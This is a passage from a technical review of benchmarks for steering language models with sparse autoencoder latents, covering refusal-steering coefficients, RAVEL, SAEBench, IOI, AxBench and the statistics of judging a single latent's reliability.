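B(α) is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses when the coefficient is α. The coefficients tested were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. The latents were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and an earlier check had confirmed that steering with them changed the output.

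Some latents never raised the refusal rate enough, so their α\* is known only to be above 20 (right-censored). Khan and colleagues calculated rank correlations both without these latents and with all of them tied at the highest rank. The table shows the correlations between α\* and crowding, defined as the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. A negative correlation means that more crowded latents tended to need smaller coefficients.

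| Model and layer | Latents | Never reached the threshold | Median α\* of the rest | Correlation without censored latents | Correlation with all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | 3 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, wider dictionary | 100 | 11 | 3 | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | 3 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | 3 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
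| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | 5 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0 | 5 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | 5 | −0.220 | −0.220 |

The strongest correlation, −0.546, is from a setting where almost every latent reached the threshold. Where many latents failed to reach it, the correlation depends more on how the failures are handled. In layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model, including them cut the correlation by more than half. If isolation makes latents hard to steer, including them should have strengthened it, because the latents that fail should be especially isolated. On Qwen3-8B, crowded latents were more likely to fail, and crowding did not predict α\* among the latents that succeeded.

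The method also failed in layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model. The researchers scaled their coefficients by the size of the activations, which were about 2.5 times as large there as in layer 22. Much of the text became incoherent, so they excluded this layer from their main conclusions.

Crowding can help rank latents, but it did not predict the coefficient each one needs. Regressions on crowding, nearest-neighbour cosine and co-activation explained at most 7% of the variance in log α\* for held-out latents, and in some settings did worse than guessing the average. This is partly because the set of coefficients was coarse. In layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, 87 of the 88 latents that reached the threshold had an α\* of 2, 3 or 5. Starting every latent at 3 would usually be within one step of the right value, without measuring crowding.

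Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which missed many of them. When they checked 160 answers with an independent judge, the search had found 57.5% of the refusals, though nearly all the answers it flagged were real refusals. If the search found the same share of refusals at every strength, a measured rise of 10 points would correspond to a true rise of about 17. The researchers argue that the errors make their α\* values too high and their correlations too weak.

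That argument works best if the errors are similar across latents and strengths, but they were not. The keywords agreed with the judge on 78% of all answers, but on only 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. Latents that need strong steering may therefore look harder to steer than they are. A latent that leads to explicit refusals may also look easier to steer than one that leads to polite deflections. The researchers removed answers that were very short, looped or highly improbable, but these rules could miss the recycled phrases that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found.

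### Easy to steer, but not necessarily clean

Khan and colleagues looked for evidence that a crowded latent also acts through its neighbours. Adding αd to an activation moves it by α cos θ along a neighbour's direction, where θ is the angle between d and that direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the selected latents as the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents were.

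Duan found that crowded latents caused more collateral change in GPT-2-small, so a low α\* does not guarantee a clean edit. But Duan steered with every latent at the same coefficient, and a crowded latent may need a smaller one to produce the intended effect. Suppose a crowded latent reaches the threshold at a coefficient of 2 and has a cosine of 0.4 with a neighbour, while an isolated latent needs 5 and has a cosine of 0.2. The movement along the neighbour is 0.8 for the crowded latent and 1.0 for the isolated one, so the crowded latent disturbs its neighbour less.

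Khan and colleagues propose measuring side effects both at each latent's own α\* and at a shared coefficient of 1, but they have not yet done so. It therefore remains unclear whether crowded latents cause more side effects for the same intended effect.

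## Tests on tasks with a known correct answer

Refusal counts and tests for damaged text depend on rules for classifying the answers a model gives after an edit, and those rules can be wrong. On a task with a known answer, the researcher specifies before the edit which answer should change, what it should become, and which answers should stay the same. The researcher can then score the result by comparing the model's next token with the expected one, without a judge.

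### How RAVEL scores an edit

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It includes 3,552 cities, each with six attributes, including country, language and continent, and has 150 prompt templates for the cities. Researchers generally keep only the prompts that the unedited model answers correctly.

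Suppose the aim is to change the country of Paris from France to Japan.

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the latents at the city's last token.
2. Run it on "The city of Paris is located in the country of". At the last token of "Paris", replace the values of selected latents with those from Tokyo.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Japan".
4. Make the same edit on prompts about the language and continent of Paris, and check that the answers are still "French" and "Europe".

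If mᵢ is 1 for the selected latents and 0 for the rest, the edited code is

zᵢ′ = mᵢ zᵢ(Tokyo) + (1 − mᵢ) zᵢ(Paris)

The score averages two success rates:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the other city's value. Iso is the share of prompts about each remaining attribute on which the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes. If the model gives the other city's country on 70% of country prompts, and its answers stay correct on 60% of language prompts and 90% of continent prompts, then Cause is 0.70, Iso is 0.75, and the score, which is their average, is 0.725.

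Leaving the model unchanged gives a RAVEL score of 0.5, because Cause is 0 and Iso is 1. Replacing everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo changes all the answers together, so its score can't be much above 0.5 either. The baseline for RAVEL scores is therefore 0.5, not 0.

RAVEL's Cause score is useful for judging reliability because it is a success rate. A very large effect on some prompts cannot make up for failure on others, as it can when researchers average changes in logits. The dataset also has separate splits for testing an edit on new entities and on new prompt templates.

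In 2024, SAEs did badly on both new entities and new templates. On Llama 2 7B they scored 0.486 and 0.468 respectively, slightly worse than making no edit. The best method scored 0.601 and 0.656. It learned its own directions from examples of the desired edits, including cases where the answer should not change. The SAEs were also handicapped because Huang and colleagues chose latents with a classifier that predicted the attribute from activations, and activations alone do not determine what an edit will do.

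### Current scores by dictionary type

Karvonen and colleagues removed that handicap in SAEBench by choosing latents according to the results of edits. They trained the mask m on 7,000 examples, half requiring the answer to change and half requiring it to stay the same, and scored it on 3,000 others. The examples covered the country, language and continent of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. They used the 500 entities and 90 templates that the model handled most accurately. They dropped the error term because keeping it often lowered the score by about 0.02. A supervised method that learned its own directions reached 0.87, which serves as an approximate ceiling.

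*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes scores for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows some of these scores.

| Latents in dictionary | L0 | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 22 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 | 82 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 16,000 | 445 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
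| 65,000 | 21 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 65,000 | 72 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 65,000 | 297 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 million | 19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1 million | 73 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 1 million | 207 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The score depends much more on L0 than on dictionary size. Even in the best of these rows, the edit leaves the target unchanged on more than a quarter of prompts.

The same work reports scores of about 0.72 to 0.75 for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with 16,000 to 524,000 latents. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can differ between tokens. A JumpReLU dictionary with an L0 of 22 scores much lower, but the gap largely disappears at higher L0. In a direct comparison at an L0 of 160, Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.720 for BatchTopK and 0.722 for JumpReLU.

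Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found a clearer ranking on RAVEL, with Matryoshka dictionaries best and ReLU dictionaries worst. In the newer scores, ReLU may still be behind, but Matryoshka has no obvious lead over BatchTopK. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that makes BatchTopK latents less likely to split one concept between them, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same.

Small differences between dictionaries' scores can come from the random seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench on one Gemma Scope dictionary with five different seeds. The Disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the standard deviation for Cause was 0.019. Since Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, Iso must have fallen by almost as much as Cause rose. Each training run apparently produces a mask with a different balance between changing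 the target and protecting the rest. If two dictionaries are each run once, their Cause scores would have to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to be reliable.

Repeating the test on one dictionary also doesn't show how much the score varies between training runs. For the two dictionary types that Korznikov and colleagues compared, the score had a standard deviation of almost 0.05 across three seeds. A difference of 0.02 between two types is therefore weak evidence that one type is better if researchers trained only one dictionary of each.

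The layer matters even more. At layer 19 of the same model, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries both scored about 0.51, hardly better than no edit. By that layer, the model may have already copied the facts about the city to later tokens, so editing the city's own token would have little effect. Karvonen and colleagues describe this in a spelling task, where removing latents from a word stops having any effect in later layers.

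### What a RAVEL score says about one latent

A RAVEL score measures how well a set of latents works together with a mask trained to use them. When Hoang and colleagues ran the country test on dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, the mask selected 12,900 latents from the ReLU dictionary, 3,654 from the Matryoshka one and 2,828 from the TopK one. Most of these are inactive for any given city, so a single edit changes far fewer, though it can still involve dozens. Few of the selected latents had a consistent effect on the logits when removed one at a time.

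The mask can also work well with a poor dictionary, which would explain why dictionaries with almost random decoder directions matched fully trained ones on this test. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely at random, the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.59, still above 0.5. Training the mask can apparently find a combination that works among thousands of directions, even if no single direction represents a country.

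The test also requires some odd edits. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, but the test counts "Asia" as an error when the edit targets the country. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tried had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. A score below 1 may therefore reflect how the model stores these facts rather than a fault in the dictionary.

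RAVEL's prompts are short and templated, and it scores only the next token, so it would not detect a model that answers "Japan" but mentions the French government in its next sentence. The mask also works for a single attribute that researchers chose in advance and for which they have thousands of labelled examples. Someone who wants to make a chatbot more cautious or more formal has no comparable set of examples.

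### SAEBench tests that suppress latents

Three other SAEBench tests use interventions with known labels. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then zero the latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on biographies without this correlation:

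SCR = (A_ablated − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

Each A is the accuracy at recognising the profession, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that task. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and A_ideal is 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, dentists and attorneys. Zeroing the latents for dentists should make the dentist classifier less accurate without affecting the others. The score is the accuracy lost by the targeted classifier minus the accuracy lost by the others.

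Chanin found that neither SCR nor TPP reliably identifies better dictionaries. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Chanin also tested both on synthetic data whose true features were known. At the usual setting of ten latents, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and TPP scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well a dictionary matched the true features. RAVEL could not be checked this way because it needs a real language model to edit.

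The remaining test suppresses knowledge of biology by clamping 10 or 20 latents to negative values. The edited model should fail questions about dangerous biology but still answer questions on history, geography, computer science and ageing. Karvonen and colleagues use only questions that the unedited model gets right in every ordering of the options, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

They try 16 combinations of settings, discard those that reduce accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and report the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. The score is therefore for the best edit they found, and a typical setting would do worse. For Gemma Scope dictionaries, the score also depended heavily on the layer and was near zero at the latest layer tested in each of two models.

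### Completing a sentence with the right name

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to". The correct answer is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Researchers can generate any number of these sentences, and they know which names appear in each one, in which order, and which is repeated. They can use these facts as labels to learn a supervised direction for each fact, then compare edits made with those directions to edits made with SAE latents.

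Makelov, Lange and Nanda ran a test of this kind in 2024 with GPT-2 small. Their supervised directions described the model's computations on the task well and provided a standard for judging SAEs. But they had not tried to get the best performance out of each kind of SAE, which partly explains the SAEs' weak results. Later that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) compared ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs more systematically. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how active it is.

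A simple, low-compute rule for choosing which SAEs to edit with greatly improved the results. TopK and gated SAEs generally did better than the others, and TopK SAEs almost matched the supervised directions. This suggests that a poor steering result may reflect the choice of dictionary, and that SAEs in general may steer better than such a result implies. But the finding covers only selected dictionaries on one narrow task, and it does not show how a dictionary chosen without such a rule would perform.

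IOI has not become a standard test for newer models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that building the supervised directions takes detailed knowledge of the task, which makes the approach hard to scale. SAGE, a framework Venhoff and colleagues introduced later in 2024, automates the search for the relevant parts of the model and compares SAEs with supervised directions across layers. The more recent copying tasks of Hoang and colleagues, like IOI, require the model to retrieve a word from the prompt. Most latents for those tasks had no single direction of effect, so success at replacing one name with another in IOI does not show that a fixed edit would work on every sentence.

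### Comparing SAEs with other ways to edit activations

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses short passages of text instead of one-token answers. It treats four interpretability methods as encoders that turn an activation into readable numbers, and gives each a way to turn edited numbers back into an activation.

| Method | What the numbers represent | Way back to the activation |
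|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | A score for each vocabulary token, from applying the unembedding matrix early | Approximate inverse of that matrix |
| Tuned lens | The same scores after a learned transformation | Approximate inverse of the combined matrix |
| SAE | Activations of latents | The decoder |
| Linear probe | A prediction for one concept | Add a multiple of the probe's weights |

For the lenses and SAEs, the edit sets the chosen number to

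zᵢ′ = α max(z)

so any α above 1 makes it the largest number in the code. Steering vectors and ordinary prompting served as baselines.

The ten targets were words or phrases such as "coffee", "chess", "yoga" and "San Francisco". Bhalla and colleagues wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them, for example "What is your favorite dad joke?", and generated 30 tokens for each prompt. An edit succeeded if the target appeared in those tokens. They measured an edit's strength by the relative distance it moved the activation, ‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, so that they could compare methods with different coefficients.

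A word match does not measure the quality of an answer. When steered with one SAE latent for yoga, Gemma 2 2B wrote that "the coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree", which counts as a success. The researchers therefore also had Llama 3.1 8B rate each answer's coherence, including its relevance to the prompt. These ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

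Across GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the logit lens and tuned lens generally gave the best results of the four interpretability methods. When coherence stayed within one point of the unedited model's average, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed larger edits and lost more coherence to reach the same success rate. Prompting did better than all of these methods.

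The comparison favours the lenses because a lens edit raises the score of the word that the success test looks for. An SAE latent that made a model write about espresso and roasting would fail if the word "coffee" never appeared. The distance measure also counts against SAEs, because the SAE edits drop the error term, which changes the activation even before any steering.

Bhalla and colleagues mainly blame inaccurate labels. They chose latents by searching for their labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, and a latent labelled as coffee sometimes turned out to be about beans. Their results are therefore a fair test of picking a latent by its label, but not of the best latent in the dictionary. Arad and colleagues later tried to solve this selection problem with their output score. Another group independently developed AxBench, a steering benchmark, and reached similar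 conclusions about SAEs and prompting.

Three broader targets were religious language, gendered language and writing in French. Prompting was again generally best, especially for French. The logit lens could not be used for French because no small set of tokens represents a language. No other method did consistently well across models and targets. SAE edits often led to heavy repetition or false statements, such as that the piano is "a Christian Muslim", which contains two words that a religious keyword detector might look for.

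## Benchmarks that score generated text

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge steered answers instead of searching them for target words. SAE latents scored far below prompting and several other methods. Later studies report much better scores for latents, but part of the improvement comes from differences in scoring.

### How AxBench scores an answer

The concepts in AxBench are labels of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, most of them written by language models. One is "error messages related to system calls and file operations". Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, using the chat versions of both models. To steer towards a concept, they added the decoder direction of the latent that the label came from. This tested whether a label based on a latent's activations also described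 its effect.

For each concept, they drew ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of requests for testing chatbots. They generated up to 128 tokens per instruction at each of 14 steering coefficients, scaled to the latent's maximum activation. They used five of the instructions to choose the best coefficient for that concept and the other five to score it.

GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points:

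- **Concept (c):** how well the answer includes the concept.
- **Instruction (i):** how closely the answer relates to the instruction.
- **Fluency (f):** how fluent the text is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a rating of 0 on any of the three makes the score 0. The only possible scores are therefore 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

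| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

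For prompting, Wu and colleagues had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, then placed it before the user's request. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction that both detects the concept and steers towards it. Difference in means computes a steering vector from texts with and without the concept.

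No score lies between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at most 19.1% of answers scored above zero, and as few as 9.6% if all of those scored 2. At least 80.9% of the answers steered with latents in layer 20 of the larger model therefore got a zero for concept, instruction or fluency. With prompting, at least 54% of answers scored above zero.

### Possible reasons for the low scores

The trained methods and difference in means used up to 144 labelled examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate, while the SAE was trained without labels. To compensate, Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the SAE latent that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it.

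This improved detection. Given one text with the concept and one without, the chosen latent ranked them correctly about 92% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the latent that the label came from. But the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so better evidence about what activates a latent did not help find one that steers well.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the result to the labels, since automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. Long technical labels are also hard to work into an answer on another subject. But the labels cannot explain the whole gap, because prompting used the same ones and scored more than five times as high in the larger model.

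Clamping scored only 0.088 on average, compared with 0.165 for additive steering. Oddly, small clamping values had effects similar to those of large ones, possibly because the paper's formula calculates the latent's current value without the encoder's offset or threshold. If the code does the same, an inactive latent with a raw value of −40 gets a push of 40 even when the target value is zero. The result is therefore weak evidence against clamping in general.

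### Filtering latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench tested too many latents that only track the input. To compute a latent's input score, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most, then measure the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear in this list.

To calculate the output score, they strongly amplify the latent on one neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, its weighted probability is

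P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. With Gemma's large vocabulary, even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 0.4%, so the output score is almost the same as the probability that steering gives to one favoured token. The score was 0.808 for the "hair" latent and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in roughly the last third, and both were low in the middle layers. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did tended to produce words that often accompany the main token. For instance, steering with a latent for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

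They then steered with these latents on 50 sentence openings and counted the listed tokens in each 20-token continuation. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 for all latents to 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random did not help. This test somewhat favours the output score, because both use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a more independent test, since its judge checks the text for the label's concept.

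| Minimum output score | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In Arad and colleagues' experiment, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Their unfiltered latents in layer 31 already scored 0.387, almost as high as ReFT-r1's 0.401 in AxBench. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered latents with the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140.

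Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores may be higher than those of Wu and colleagues because of different instructions or an unstable judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took many of the instructions from other datasets. They also averaged each rating over the five test instructions before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaged the results.

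Averaging the ratings across answers before combining them can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. For example, one answer might contain the concept but ignore the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, while another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Both score 0 in AxBench. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, although neither answer contains the concept and also follows the instruction.

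The filter also changes which concepts the average score includes. Arad and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 concepts passed. In their sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents, and the best AxBench result used a threshold of 0.1. If 30% of the concepts passed and the rest were scored as zero, an average of 0.546 would become 0.16.

Arad and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from AxBench, so those scores still cover every concept. The concepts left after filtering may also be easier for prompting or ReFT-r1, especially if their latents promote a single clear word. A fair comparison would rerun those methods on the remaining concepts with the same judge and instructions. Even against the copied scores, the filtered latents reached only 87% of ReFT-r1's score in layer 20. The 90.7% that Arad and colleagues report matches the ratio to LoRA's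 score, which was lower than ReFT-r1's.

The filter is still useful for choosing among latents because it needs only one forward pass and no labelled data. But an output score from one neutral prompt cannot show whether the effect holds in other contexts. Calculating the score on many varied prompts and keeping the lowest few values would test reliability with little compute.

### New labels from tagged posts

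To get better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active. They counted the latent as predicting a tag if this share exceeded a threshold chosen separately for each pair of latent and tag.

They scored each pair with a version of the F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy:

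F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent detects, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it wrongly flags. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so each false positive counts about ten times as much as in an ordinary F1 score.

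The adjusted score favours latents with few false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have a tag. One latent detects 60 of them with 20 false alarms, and another detects 40 with only 2. The ordinary F1 score is higher for the first latent (0.67 against 0.56), but the adjusted score is higher for the second (0.50 against 0.33).

Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs. They tested each pair on 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions, using layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. For each pair, they tried 20 clamping values and used repeated cross-validation, so they never scored a value on the instructions used to choose it.

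With tags from several forums as labels, latents scored close to LoRA's result in AxBench but still below prompting. However, LoRA's score came from the original concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so they were easier, and LoRA might have improved too if Jørgensen and Hansen had trained it on them.

On the concept rating alone, the new labels closed most of the gap between latents and prompting, so the latents usually introduced the intended topic. The remaining difference in overall scores must come mostly from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful in products than in research.

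Tuning the strength for each latent probably does not explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues had already chosen a strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen believed that it had used one strength for all latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench. The selected latents steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the pipeline found better latents as well as better labels. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

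That last finding is surprising, because the rest of the pipeline uses only activations, and activations predicted steering poorly in AxBench. The finding may be because user tags are broad topics, while many automatic labels describe particular tokens. A latent that is active throughout posts about baseball may be more likely to steer towards baseball than one that responds to a particular word.

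Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on layer 32 with seven of the forums. The improvement also appeared in layer 17, which they had not used for tuning, so it does not depend entirely on choices made for one layer. But they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public collection of SAEs for that model. How well the method works may depend on the model or on the SAEs.

### When the judge is wrong

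Some of the zeros in these scores are the judge's mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers where steering had clearly introduced the intended topic or something close to it, but the judge gave a concept rating of 0:

- With a latent for "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth.
- With a latent for "cavalry", it rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" with a horse in place of the chicken.
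- With a latent for "spain", it wrote a short program with its comment and output in Spanish.

Only the "cavalry" error affects the overall score. That answer got 1 on both other ratings, so correcting its concept rating to 1 would raise its score from 0 to 1. The "training" answer also got 0 for fluency, and the "spain" answer also got 0 for following the instruction, so both would still score 0.

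The judge's scores can also be generous. When asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, a model steered with a "dinosaur" latent suggested "Jurassic Jigs" and "Fossil Hunters". The answer received 2 for following the instruction and 1.5 overall. Arad and colleagues' version of the judge's prompt bases the instruction-following rating only on whether the answer is on topic, regardless of how informative it is. A fluent, relevant answer could therefore receive full marks even if it is wrong.

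Jørgensen and Hansen also asked a small group of Danish students to rate answers. The students tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another. The trial was too small to rule out this bias.

A judge that misses indirect references can make a latent's effect look inconsistent. If the "spain" latent produces the word "Spain" on some prompts and Spanish text on others, its effect may be consistent, but the judge would mark some outputs as successes and others as failures. Averaging over more prompts does not remove this error.

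Human ratings of a sample can help correct it. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of real successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

q = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)

A measured rate of 50% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 60%. This correction works only if the error rates are similar for the methods or latents being compared. Random errors are easier to reduce. Wu and colleagues ran the judge at a temperature of 1, which makes its ratings vary, so rating each answer several times would reduce the noise.

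### Finding latents with agents and neighbours

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can find latents for given concepts, such as text in Portuguese or descriptions of clinical symptoms. Each of the 20 concepts came with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents from Gemma 2 9B. An agent could write its own test texts and see which latents they activated, but it had no tool for steering. It then had to submit one latent.

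The researchers compared the latents submitted by the agents with those chosen by experts. The best agent at separating texts about the concept from other texts scored 92.91 out of 100, against 98.92 for the experts. The best agent at steering scored only 31.47, against 57.75 for the experts. This fits the AxBench result, where labelled texts improved detection but not steering. The agents might close some of the gap if they could try steering with candidate latents before choosing.

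For the steering score, a judge rated how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. The researchers then subtracted the average rating for unsteered answers or for answers steered with a random direction of the same length, whichever was higher. Without this subtraction, a common concept could score well because it would have appeared anyway. The experts' score of 57.75 corresponds to a gain of 2.3 points on the judge's scale.

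Negative gains count as zero, so the score does not distinguish a latent that does nothing from one that pushes the model away from the concept. The score also leaves out damage to the text, which the researchers recorded separately. They calibrated the strength of the agents' latents on five extra prompts but used a fixed strength for the experts' latents, so the comparison is not quite equal.

Choosing a single latent may also miss part of a concept, because SAEs often split one concept across several latents with similar decoder directions. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that rank latents by how their activations differ between desired and undesired text, then steer with many top-ranked latents at once. In one test, they kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51st to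 150th. Some of the resulting sets worked better than the original top 100.

Their alternative starts with highly ranked latents and adds each one's nearest neighbours from a larger pool. They multiply each neighbour's weight by its cosine similarity to the closest original latent. They tested this with four ranking methods on three tasks: following a given source when it conflicts with the model's knowledge, changing sentiment and reducing toxicity.

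Average success rates rose in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for reducing toxicity in Llama. Some neighbours had little obvious connection to the original latent. For example, a latent labelled as being about values in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, with a cosine of 0.44. These experiments used large sets of latents, so they do not show whether any single latent became more reliable.

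### The same average can hide different reliability

AxBench was designed to compare methods, and its average over 500 concepts is well suited to that but much less informative about how reliable any one latent is. A latent that scores 1 in every context has the same average as one that scores 2 in half of them and 0 in the rest. Someone who needs a modest effect every time should choose the first, though someone who can generate several answers and keep the best might prefer the second.

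The same problem arises between latents. Suppose 15% of all answers score above zero. A few latents might work on almost every prompt while the others never work, or every latent might work on about 15% of prompts. Choosing latents well would fix the low success rate in the first case but wouldn't help in the second.

Five test answers per latent are enough to distinguish these extremes. If every latent had a 15% chance of success on each prompt, the probability of a latent succeeding on at least four of the five would be about 0.2%, so only about one in 500 latents should do that well. A much larger number would show that some latents are better than others. Reporting how many latents succeeded on each number of prompts, from zero to five, would therefore be more useful than reporting only the average.

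Five prompts are far too few to judge an individual latent. The table shows 95% Wilson confidence intervals for a latent that succeeds on 80% of the tested prompts.

| Successful prompts | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

An edit that succeeds on five out of five prompts could still have a true success rate of 57%. To be 95% confident that an edit fails on fewer than 5% of prompts, a researcher would need 59 successes without a failure. These calculations assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the situations where someone will use the latent, so fifty paraphrases of one question would provide much less evidence than fifty different questions.

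The researcher should also define success before steering. For AxBench, it could mean that all three ratings are at least 1, or that the concept rating is 2 and neither of the others is 0. The researcher should then compare each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt. This would reveal prompts where the concept would have appeared anyway and prompts where steering made it less likely. Steering vectors often cause such reversals, but AxBench's overall score cannot show them because it cannot go below zero.

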